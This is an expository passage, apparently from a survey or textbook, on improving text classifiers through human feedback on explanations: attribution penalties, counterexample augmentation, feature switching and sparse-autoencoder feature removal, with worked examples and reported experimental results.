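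Das and colleagues also tested algorithms that learn from unlabeled messages. One of them, generalized expectation, can use the suggestion that "sale" indicates the for-sale category by training the classifier to put about 90% of messages containing the word there. It scored 0.82 with ideal words but did worse than every other algorithm with words from real people. The suggestions were its only guidance, so it had no labeled messages to outweigh a poor one. A support vector machine that used unlabeled messages also did worse with real people's suggestions than an ordinary one did with none. An experiment using only ideal words would not have shown either failure.

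People who see explanations can also make a classifier worse. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, report that in their earlier work on email, some users' corrections lowered the quality of predictions. Such cases don't show that the explanations caused the harm, because people also give harmful advice when they haven't seen explanations.

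### Counting the same evidence twice

An explanation can cause a problem even if it is faithful and the user reads it correctly. Suppose a program estimates from its training reviews that there is a 70% chance the word "sturdy" matters for predicting a product's rating. It shows this figure to a user who has no opinion and accepts it. If the program treats the answer as independent evidence, it multiplies the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves, and its estimate rises to 84% even though the user has added no information. If the original pattern was a coincidence in the training data, the user's agreement has made the program more confident in it.

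Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this by estimating what the user knew beforehand. They assume that the user combines that knowledge with the displayed figure according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. If m is the program's estimate and u is the user's answer, the user's own evidence is

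[u ÷ (1 − u)] ÷ [m ÷ (1 − m)]

The program multiplies its odds by this number. If a user accepts the 70%, the number is 1 and the estimate does not change. If a user answers 90%, the number is 3.86 and the estimate rises to 90%. Without the correction, the estimate would rise to 95%.

The researchers tried this with 48 participants, all students or researchers, but excluded three for leaving most questions blank or rushing. Participants used sliders to judge how likely each of 70 words and phrases was to help predict the star ratings of kitchen products. The researchers trained a linear model on 500 Amazon reviews and tested it on 4,649 others. Each slider started at the model's estimate for 22 participants and at zero for the other 23.

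| Feedback | Average squared error on test reviews |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who saw no estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who saw estimates | 1.744 |
| From people who saw estimates, after the correction | 1.705 |

The estimates influenced people's answers. The model gave "heavy" a 20% chance of being relevant, and the average answer was 36% among people who saw this estimate and 52% among those who didn't. But the uncorrected feedback still improved the predictions, about as much as feedback from people who had seen no estimates. In this experiment, counting evidence twice made the improvement smaller than it could have been, but didn't make the model worse than before.

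The correction lowered the error for all 22 people, including the ten who said they had mostly ignored the estimates. This is a little surprising because the method assumes that everyone uses them. If someone ignores the display and independently arrives at 70%, the formula wrongly treats the answer as uninformative. Daee and colleagues accept that people aren't fully rational, and suggest that a slider's starting position may itself pull answers toward it.

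They also warn that the problem extends to data held out for checking a model. If people keep adjusting the model in response to its results on that data, the data becomes part of the training, and an improvement on it may not carry over to new texts. In a sentiment study discussed in a later section, scores rose on the development set but not on the test set.

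## Retraining a neural model to change its explanations

A standard BERT classifier has about 110 million parameters, and no single parameter is the weight for "Marlowe", so the forum developer has to retrain the classifier to make it ignore the name. Deleting the name from every training post would work, but deletion is less suitable for a word like "starter", which is a bad clue in some posts and a good one in others. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to apply a correction only to the texts where a person made it. One way is to add training examples that change the rejected word but keep the label. Another is to add a penalty to the training loss (the number that training minimizes) when the model's attributions disagree with the person's marks.

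### Adding counterexamples

CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, combines active learning with LIME. It repeats these steps:

1. The program picks an unlabeled text, usually one that the classifier is unsure about.
2. It shows the person the text, the predicted label and the words that LIME scores highest.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but some of the highlighted words are irrelevant, the person marks those words.
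4. For each marked word, the program makes a few copies of the text in which only that word is missing or different. Every copy keeps the original label.
5. The program adds the text and the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

Suppose the forum classifier correctly files a post from Marlowe about compost under gardening, but mainly because of the name. The developer marks "Marlowe", and the program adds three copies with other signatures, all labeled gardening. The name is no help with these copies, so the classifier has to learn from "compost". But none of the copies is a cooking post signed by Marlowe, so the name still predicts gardening well whenever it appears.

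The method works with any classifier and any kind of attribution, because it only changes the training data. Teso and Kersting tested it on a neural network that classifies pictures of clothing. They added a small gray square to each picture, whose shade indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network got 48% of the test pictures right. When they added one copy of each training picture with a randomly shaded square, it got 82% right. With more copies, it beat the 85% achieved by penalizing attributions.

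CAIPI's best-known result comes from this image test, in which a program that knew where the squares were supplied the corrections. Teso and Kersting assumed that these corrections were correct and complete. Their text experiment used logistic regression on posts about atheism and Christianity, again with simulated corrections. LIME's explanations came to agree better with a list of relevant words that a program had chosen, but they report the classifier's accuracy only in a graph.

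### Penalizing attributions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, leave the training examples alone and change the loss:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n, k, d | A training text, a label and an input feature, such as a word |
| yₙₖ | 1 if k is the correct label for text n, otherwise 0 |
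| ŷₙₖ | The probability that the model gives to label k for text n |
| A_nd | 1 if a person marked feature d as irrelevant in text n, otherwise 0 |
| ∂/∂x_nd | The gradient, or how fast the quantity after it changes when feature d changes slightly |
| θᵢ | One of the model's parameters |
| λ₁, λ₂ | Numbers that set how much the penalties count |

The part before λ₁ is the ordinary loss, which is small when the model gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The part with λ₁ grows when the model is sensitive to a feature someone has rejected. The part with λ₂, a common safeguard, keeps the parameters small. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the ordinary loss and the penalty for rejected features about the same size.

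This kind of retraining penalizes a rejected feature instead of removing it because people's marks may be imprecise. If the feature is useful enough, the model can keep using it despite the penalty. The retraining also doesn't reward large gradients on relevant features, since even an important word can have a gradient close to zero.

The number of marks a model needs depends on how the training program uses them. In a test with tiny colored images, two rules fitted the training data equally well, and the network always learned the same one. It needed marks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 marked images were enough.

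If nobody has marked which features a model should ignore, Ross and colleagues suggest training one model, then training another with a penalty for relying on the features the first used most, and repeating this until accuracy drops. This produces several models that are accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them.

Later versions of the penalty often have a simpler form, L = L_task + λ × Φ(r̂, r). L_task is the ordinary loss, r̂ is the list of attributions, r is the person's list of marks (usually 1 for relevant words and 0 for the rest), and Φ measures the difference between the lists. For example, if the attributions are 0.9 for "Marlowe" and 0.1 for "compost" and the marks are 0 and 1, the average difference is 0.9.

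### Carrying out "ignore 'not'"

Both methods assume that the person is right about which words are irrelevant, but the person can be wrong. The "not good" model from earlier outputs +2 for "good" and −2 for "not good". Its Shapley values for "not good" were 0 for "good" and −2 for "not", so someone could easily, but wrongly, tell it to ignore "not".

CAIPI would delete "not" and keep the label, which creates the training example "good" with a negative label. Suppose the training data contain one example of "good" with a target of +2, and CAIPI adds one with a target of −2. If training minimizes the squared error, the model's output for "good" becomes the average of the two targets, 0. If CAIPI adds three, the output becomes −1, and the model classifies "good" as negative.

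The penalty adds no false labels. If g is the output for "good" and h is the output for "not good", the effect of "not" is h − g, and training minimizes

(g − 2)² + (h + 2)² + λ(h − g)²

The solution is g = 2 ÷ (1 + 2λ) and h = −g. With λ = 1, the outputs are +0.67 and −0.67, so the model still classifies both texts correctly but with less confidence. With λ = 10, they are about +0.1 and −0.1, and one unrelated word could change either label. When λ is small, this mistake does less harm with the penalty than with CAIPI, but a small λ also weakens the effect of good corrections.

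*Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) shows why CAIPI goes wrong when a rejected feature is relevant. In a linear model, changing a feature can leave the label the same only if that feature's weight is zero. The paper proposes asking the person for the correct attribution, R, and giving the altered copy a target of y − R, where y is the original target. Suppose the text is "not good", with a target of −2. The correct attribution for "not" is its effect when added to "good", which is −4, so the copy that says "good" gets the correct target, −2 − (−4) = +2. If the person gave the Shapley value of −2 instead, the target would be 0.

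In simulations with linear models, one fully correct explanation repaired the model completely. When CAIPI was told to ignore a feature that mattered only a little, its errors grew with every round. On a house-price dataset, CAIPI did worse than correcting the targets alone. None of these tests used text, and in most of them the corrections came from a model that the researchers treated as the truth.

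For a classifier with two labels, the method amounts to asking whether removing a word would change the label. People can answer that for "not good" without understanding attribution scores.

### Correcting with a click

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that lets users set the penalty's targets through a simple display. In a text with highlighted words, the user clicks on a word and chooses to add it, which sets its target attribution to 1, or remove it, which sets the target to 0. The user can also work from a list of words ranked by average importance, where removing a word applies to every text that contains it. XMD then retrains the model with the penalty.

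When users correct explanations one text at a time, XMD shows only texts that the model labeled correctly. The attributions explain the predicted label, so adding words to the explanation of a wrong prediction would reinforce the wrong label.

Lee and colleagues trained BigBird, a BERT-type model for long texts, on short film reviews. To test accuracy, they simulated the feedback with words that annotators had previously marked as reasons for the labels, rather than having people use the tool. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

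| Test reviews | No corrections | Penalty on squared differences | Penalty on absolute differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, as in training | 93.4 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| Amazon products | 89.1 | 88.4 | 92.3 |
| Yelp restaurants | 89.0 | 91.8 | 94.4 |
| Long film reviews | 82.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |

The abstract mentions gains of up to 18%, but the largest gain here is 12.5 percentage points, on long film reviews.

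The results for hate speech were less encouraging. The simulated correction was to ignore words for groups of people, such as "muslims", which is sensible because the words themselves aren't hateful. Lee and colleagues tried six versions of the penalty on three out-of-distribution datasets. Accuracy rose in 10 of the 18 cases and fell in 8, with changes ranging from +3.4 to −5.2 points. Depending on how the program applies it, a reasonable correction can therefore lower accuracy even when no one has misread an attribution.

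In a speed test, two graduate students took about 60 seconds to mark a text with XMD and 110 seconds to mark the important words from scratch.

### Correcting how words act together

A user of XMD can't say that "not" matters only because of what it does to "good". In 2021, Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, made this possible by adding interactions to the penalty:

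L = L′ + α(L_attr + L_inter)

L′ is the ordinary loss, and α sets the strength of the penalties. L_attr is the sum of the squared differences between the attributions and the targets set by the user's advice, and L_inter is the same sum for interactions. A target is 0 if the user wants to lower the score and 1 if the user wants to raise it. The interaction between two phrases is the attribution of one minus its attribution when the other is hidden. In the example, adding "not" changes the output by −4 when "good" is present and by 0 when "good" is hidden, so the interaction is −4, as before.

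The user has to do much more than click. After labeling the text and looking at the highlighted words, the user describes the faulty pattern in a restricted kind of English. In the paper's example, a model labels "They prove more distressing than attractive" as positive and gives "distressing" too little weight. The user writes that X is "distressing", Y is "than" and Z is "attractive", that X is negative and Z is positive, and that the three come one after another. The user then gives the right label and advises raising the score of X.

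A program translates the description into a logical rule. It recognizes 301 expressions, such as "directly after", and users may have to reword a description or extend the vocabulary before the program accepts it. It then looks for unlabeled texts that match the rule, either exactly or approximately. "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining" is an approximate match because "depressing" means much the same as "distressing". Each matching text gets the same label and advice.

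The three users were computer science graduate students, and two of them checked every explanation that the third wrote. For one hate speech task, they spent 80 minutes labeling 212 texts and wrote 34 explanations. Applying these explanations to other texts produced labels for 329, about a quarter of them wrong, and advice about scores for 370. A mistaken rule about "not" would spread to other texts in the same way.

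Yao and colleagues wanted to adapt a trained model to a new source of text. They compared their method with ordinary retraining on as many labels as people could provide in the same time. The table shows BERT-Large's F-scores on the new source.

| Original source and new source | Before | Labels, same time | Explanations | Labels for all the new training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval hate speech data, then posts on Gab | 31.4 | 40.7 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
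| Posts on Stormfront, then posts on Gab | 41.9 | 45.0 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Amazon music reviews, then film reviews | 87.7 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 94.4 |

The explanations were a better use of people's time than labels in all three cases, but in the second they lowered the F-score on Stormfront posts from 59.5 to 49.0. Their effects on fairness were mixed. A measure of how unevenly false alarms are spread across identity terms dropped from 124.3 to 15.3 when BERT-Large moved from HatEval to Gab, but rose from 61.6 to 97.8 when RoBERTa did.

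Yao and colleagues also separated the two kinds of advice, using a smaller BERT and leaving out the extra labels.

| Advice used | HatEval, then Gab | Stormfront, then Gab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 42.1 |
| Interactions only | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| Word scores only | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Both | 39.9 | 45.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the word scores. Adding interactions raised the F-score by another 3.1 points in the first task and 1.1 in the second. These gains could be due to chance, because the results varied between training runs by several points in the first task and by more than one point in the second. The users could see only word scores and had to work out for themselves which words were acting together, so the experiment doesn't show how much better people's corrections would be if they could see interaction scores.

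### Whether better-looking attributions mean a better model

People tend to trust a model more when its explanations look right. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions for an image classifier, with the same images, predictions and labels in each. When the explanations came to highlight the correct pixels, 77% of the students thought the classifier had learned to classify images correctly, compared with 29% when the explanations never did.

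The penalty methods similarly assume that training a model's attributions to match the words people would choose will make the model rely on those words and predict better. But the model may not come to rely on those words, and even if it does, its predictions may not improve.

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, tried 18 combinations of attribution method and penalty formula on two tasks, deciding whether a review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained BigBird using words that people had marked in every training text. No combination significantly improved results on data from the same source as the training data. On other data, the results depended heavily on the combination. The last row of the table gives F-scores, and the others give accuracy.

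| Out-of-distribution data | No penalty | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 90.7 | 92.2 | 85.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 92.1 | 94.8 | 82.3 |
| Long film reviews | 89.8 | 96.7 | 74.7 |
| Sentence pairs | 46.2 | 55.3 | 40.9 |

A separately trained program produced the attributions behind all four of the worst results. Joshi and colleagues suggest this may be because they hadn't trained the program to produce faithful attributions. If so, misleading attributions damaged the model without any human mistake, since the penalty was adjusting scores that didn't describe what the model was doing.

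The gains may also depend little on having people mark the words. Joshi and colleagues replaced the marks with ready-made lists of sentiment words. With gradient-based attributions and the same penalty formula, accuracy on long film reviews was 95.8% with the lists and 95.5% with the marks. The lists did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation. With lists, only one version of the penalty led to a lower average failure rate there than training without one.

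Some of the gains probably also reflect unlucky training runs. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained the same type of model on the same short film reviews, but averaged 15 runs where Joshi and colleagues averaged three. Without a penalty, the model scored 82.0 on long film reviews in Lee and colleagues' test, 89.8 in Joshi and colleagues' and 91.0 (an F-score) in Ferreira and colleagues'. The best penalty raised that 91.0 only to 93.1. Ferreira and colleagues found that the penalty helped mainly by making bad runs less common.

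They then checked whether the penalty made the model rely more on the words people had marked. The penalty acted on attention weights in the network's last layer, which control how much the network draws on each word. They measured agreement with the marks on a scale where random scores would get 50 and a perfect match would get 100. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for the attention weights. It barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4, for DecompX, an attribution method that follows a word's influence through every layer and was not used in training. The penalty improved the explanation it targeted, but the model apparently still relied on much the same words.

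The "not good" model shows how this can happen. Suppose a penalty pushes the Shapley value of "not" to 0. Retraining can satisfy this penalty by changing the model's output for "not" alone from 0 to +4, while keeping +2 for "good" and −2 for "not good". Adding "not" first now changes the output by +4, and adding it after "good" changes it by −4, so the average is 0. A reader could conclude from the explanation that "not" has no effect, although the model still reverses "good" as before. The model also has a new fault in texts where "not" appears without "good".

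Ferreira and colleagues made the model really rely on the marked words by applying the penalty to attention weights combined across all layers and requiring the penalty to be close to its minimum. Agreement then rose for every attribution method they checked. But the model's F-score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on short film reviews, and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four out-of-distribution datasets. A likely reason is that the marks leave out context the model needs.

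The versions of the penalty that improved performance hardly changed which words the model used, and the versions that changed the words made performance worse. This is a serious problem for the idea behind the penalty, at least for sentiment and this one type of model. Ross and colleagues mention that shrinking a model's gradients everywhere can improve performance on new data, so some of the benefit may not depend on which words people mark.

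A developer can't easily pick out the good versions either. Ferreira and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar data didn't predict which runs did best on out-of-distribution data, and neither did agreement with people's marks on familiar or new data.

### How much accuracy plausibility costs

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, used marked words without penalizing attributions, so that the model couldn't simply learn to produce a better-looking explanation. During training, they also gave the model only the marked words from each text, and rewarded it for responding more strongly to those than to random words from the same text. They varied the weight of this reward to produce a range of models for each task, then chose one that seemed a good compromise. The table shows the change in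 LIME's agreement with the marked words, followed by the change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Model | Hate speech | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | +1.1, −0.8 | +0.5, −0.3 | +1.3, +0.1 |
| BERT-Mini | +2.5, −0.8 | +0.4, +0.3 | +0.6, +0.4 |
| Logistic regression | +7.0, −9.4 | +0.9, +0.6 | +0.4, +0.2 |

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, usually by very little, and accuracy fell in four. The largest gain in plausibility came with the largest loss of accuracy. These figures are probably optimistic, because Resck and colleagues chose the compromises using results on the test data. They retrained only the final layer of the BERT-type models, which limits how far those models could change.

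Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested a penalty on last-layer attention across more models and tasks, including detecting hate speech, detecting arguments and finding names in text. They used four small language models with 110 to 160 million parameters.

| Model | Average improvement, out of 14 task setups | Consistent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 |
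| Pythia | 7 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 56 combinations improved consistently, meaning that the improvement held up when Kamp and colleagues resampled the results of their three training runs. BERT gained the most when detecting arguments on topics that were not in its training data, where its F-score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Of the other three models, two didn't benefit on either set of topics, and ModernBERT gained 1% on familiar topics, but not consistently.

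Kamp and colleagues expected marked words to help most when a model could label a text from those words alone, but this was a poor predictor of when they helped. On hate speech, including every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than including only the words that all of them had marked. A developer who collects corrections from several people may therefore get worse results by keeping only those that everyone agrees on.

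### Giving attributions to a large language model

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and often impossible for a customer who doesn't have its parameters. A program can instead add information about attributions to the prompt. Kamp and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024), who improved the performance of models such as Mistral-7B by adding explanations from attribution methods to their prompts.

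More recent methods use attributions to help a model revise its own output. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), a language model answers a question and explains its answer in words. A program then scores each input word by adding up the absolute values of its contributions to each part of the answer. The model receives the highest-scoring words as feedback for improving its explanation. Even if this made the explanation more faithful to the model's reasoning, the answer could still be wrong for the same reason as before.

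*iFlip* (2026) applies a similar idea to counterfactual examples, which are texts altered just enough to change their label. A language model writes one and then revises it using feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a written critique, or attributions from SHAP, LIME or two other methods. Such texts could also be useful for retraining. Changing "not good" to "good" and the label to positive shows a classifier what "not" does, whereas CAIPI's copy would keep the negative label.

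In these methods, a program passes the attributions to the model without a person reading them first, which avoids one source of misreading. The instructions given to the model about how to use the attributions also matter. A list that includes both "not" and "good" as important words is correct for a model that handles negation correctly, and it contains no instruction to ignore either word. A developer who reads the scores and adds "ignore the word 'not'" to the prompt would make the same mistake as before, but could undo it by deleting that line.

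## Switching off features inside the model

A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers called hidden features, and its last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. A person can correct one of these features instead of a word. On the forum, a feature might respond to "seed starter" and "starter pots" but not to "sourdough starter", so the developer could keep the good use of "starter" without writing a rule. A decision about a feature also applies to every post, so the developer doesn't have to correct predictions one at a time.

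Features can also help in the "not good" example, where word scores led someone to tell a sound model to ignore "not". Suppose a network has one feature that equals 1 when a text contains "good", with a weight of +2, and another that equals 1 when it contains "not good", with a weight of −4. The output is +2 for "good", 0 for "not" and 2 − 4 = −2 for "not good", as before. Someone who sees that the second feature responds to "not good" and has a negative weight has no reason to remove it.

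### Word clouds and votes

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, tried this with convolutional networks, a small type of text classifier that predates BERT. Each network had 30 hidden features, ten each for phrases of two, three and four words. To calculate a feature, the network gives a number to every phrase of the right length in the text and keeps the largest. The method, also called FIND, has five steps:

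1. For each feature, a program finds the phrase in each training text that determined the feature's value.
2. It shows these phrases in a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that gave higher values.
3. Ten crowd workers say which label the cloud is relevant to, or that it could be either.
4. If the majority's answer is not the label that the network uses the feature for, the program switches the feature off.
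5. The program retrains the last layer on the original training data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The retrained layer calculates the probability of each label as

p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b)

f is the list of feature values, W holds a weight for each feature and label, b holds a constant for each label, and softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Q is a mask the same size as W, and ⊙ multiplies the entries in matching positions. Every entry in Q starts at 1. To switch a feature off, the program sets that feature's entries in Q to 0, and retraining can't bring the feature back.

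The workers see a feature's word cloud but not the label the network uses that feature for, so they can't just repeat that label. They also judge phrases, so they might see "no more problems" instead of just "problems".

### Whether people can judge the clouds

In a feasibility study, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on very little data so that some features would be poor. One task used 500 restaurant reviews, and the other used 100 product reviews to predict the product's category. The researchers scored each feature from the workers' answers, then switched the features off in groups. The table shows F-scores averaged over three networks per task.

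| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten rated best | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten in the middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten rated worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| All but the ten rated worst | 0.599 | 0.556 |

The features that people rated highly did matter more, but switching off the worst ones hardly helped. The gain of 0.011 on restaurant reviews was smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between training runs, and the score fell on product categories.

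The clouds worked less well for bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text in both directions. On restaurant reviews, switching off the ten best-rated features lowered the F-score by 0.001, compared with 0.014 for the middle ten. Any word in the text can affect a feature in these networks, so the researchers made the clouds from the words with the highest and lowest attributions. They suspect these clouds misrepresented the features. The features also overlapped so much that a network could lose 20 of them and still do nearly as well.

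### Gender bias and unfamiliar texts

The first debugging experiment was about gender bias. One set of networks classified biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and another detected abusive posts. The researchers told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either label. To measure bias, the researchers calculated the false positive rate separately for texts that mention men and texts that mention women, then added up how far each rate was from the overall rate. They did the same for false negatives.

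| | Original | After the crowd's votes | After a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon or nurse** | | | |
| Features switched off, out of 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 12 |
| False-positive gap | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| False-negative gap | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| F-score | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive or not** | | | |
| Features switched off, out of 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| False-positive gap | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
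| False-negative gap | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| F-score | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

The crowd's votes reduced the bias about surgeons and nurses with little loss in performance. On abusive posts, they worsened both the bias and the F-score. They also increased gender bias on a second collection of posts, from Wikipedia discussions.

Many features in both tasks responded to phrases that combined gender with a real clue, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". The workers could only keep or reject a whole feature, so they couldn't separate the clue from the gendered wording. They sensibly judged these phrases relevant, and the features stayed on. After the program switched off the rejected features, the retrained last layer may have relied more on these mixed ones, which would explain the increase in bias. This kind of harmful correction can happen without anyone misreading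 a word cloud.

Under the stricter rule, one person switched off every feature whose main phrases included a gendered word. This reduced the bias in both tasks but lowered the F-score on abusive posts by four points.

The second debugging experiment tested networks on unfamiliar texts. For posts about atheism and Christianity, the votes switched off an average of 14.3 of the 30 features. The F-score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. Many of the original clues for atheism were again people's names.

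Clothing reviews have no such obvious fault. Based on the votes, six features were switched off, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews. The F-score on music reviews rose only from 0.695 to 0.701, and accuracy on mixed product reviews rose only from 79.2% to 79.7%. Most of the features were already relevant to the task, so there was less to gain.

Both debugging experiments compared the corrected networks with the originals, but not with networks that had the same number of features switched off at random. No one corrected the same networks using word scores either, so the results don't show that feature clouds lead to better corrections than word scores do.

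### Splitting a language model into features

FIND becomes laborious with larger models. BERT's last layer uses 768 features, and a single one may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) as a combination of features that are easier to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

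x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is a list of activations at one place in the model, vᵢ is the direction in those activations that represents feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimizes the size of ε(x) plus λ times the sum of the feature activities. The second part pushes most activities to zero, so that a few features account for each text. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders had 64 times as many features as x has numbers. The error ε(x) contained between 1% and 15% of the variance, which a person can't inspect.

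Their method for removing features is called SHIFT. They tested it on biographies with a small language model, Pythia-70M, and a simple classifier on top of it. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

A program used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the classifier's accuracy, and selected 67 features. The researchers then looked at the words and passages that activated each one most strongly, and at the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession and set them to zero. One of these responded to female-related words in biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Finally, they retrained the classifier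 on the same biased data, without changing the language model.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

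The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer fitted the person's gender, where 50% means the two were unrelated. The last column shows accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. Removing features worked almost as well as training on balanced data. The researchers couldn't run SHIFT on individual neurons because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge.

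This is a much larger improvement than most word-level corrections have achieved, but the fault was extreme and the judges were the researchers who had introduced it. They would have recognized a gender feature more easily than someone who didn't know what was wrong. SHIFT also still relies on an attribution method, integrated gradients, to choose which features people see, so the judges would never see a feature that the method scored too low.

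### Larger models and automatic judges

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on two larger Google models released in 2024. The table shows how often the classifiers got the profession right.

| Model | Features selected | Original | Features removed | Removed, then retrained | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
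| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 69.6% | 72.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 70.8% | 77.1% | 96.0% | 94.7% |

Removal alone helped much less than it had with Pythia. It eliminated most of the influence of gender, but the classifier had learned its weights when gender perfectly predicted the label, so it probably gave the remaining features the wrong weights, a problem that retraining fixed.

The keyword method gives the classifier only a measure of how similar each text is to a list of chosen words, so nobody has to inspect features. Marks and colleagues used 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Pythia the method scored 83.3%, ten points behind SHIFT with retraining, but on the larger Gemma model the difference was only 1.3 points. For a fault this simple, listing useful words may work nearly as well as finding and removing misleading features.

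Yin and colleagues also selected features with a simple regression instead of SHIFT's search. On the smaller Gemma model, this took 47 seconds instead of 371, and accuracy after retraining was slightly higher, at 95.1%. The times exclude the manual work of deciding which features were about gender, which the regression still requires.

A language model can take over some of that work. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether features were related to gender or profession, and compared its answers with their own for 60 examples. After they adjusted the instructions, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge tended to miss related features, so a developer who relied on it could leave part of a bias in place.

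The researchers wanted to compare autoencoders, so they scored each by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

For SHIFT on Pythia without retraining, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) made it part of a standard set of tests for autoencoders.

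But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin tracked the score while autoencoders were training. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. When the test removed the usual ten, the score still fell for two of the four autoencoders in one comparison. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features. When the test removed many features, autoencoders that had recovered the known ones better tended to score worse. The benchmark picks features automatically, so these results don't test human judgment, but they do mean that a rise in accuracy after removing features is weak evidence that those features were what their labels suggested.

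### When the label is wrong

An autoencoder's features have no names until a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each one most and names it. That name can mislead in the same way as a word score. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were from 0 to 100. Features that mattered for the biography task averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for neurons. But the raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, when it responded to grammar, such as plural nouns, so a high rating doesn't guarantee that the rater understood the feature.

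In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into texts that contained no reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them without containing reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate them. No feature passed all the tests.

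Ma and colleagues suggest that the training method favors such cues because it penalizes feature activity. One feature can represent a word like "wait", but reasoning takes many forms and would need many features. Similarly, a feature could capture a spurious cue instead of the topic it appears to represent. If a feature responds to Marlowe's motto, "Dig for joy", nearly all its top examples will be posts about gardening. A developer who labels it "gardening" will keep it and leave the bug in place.

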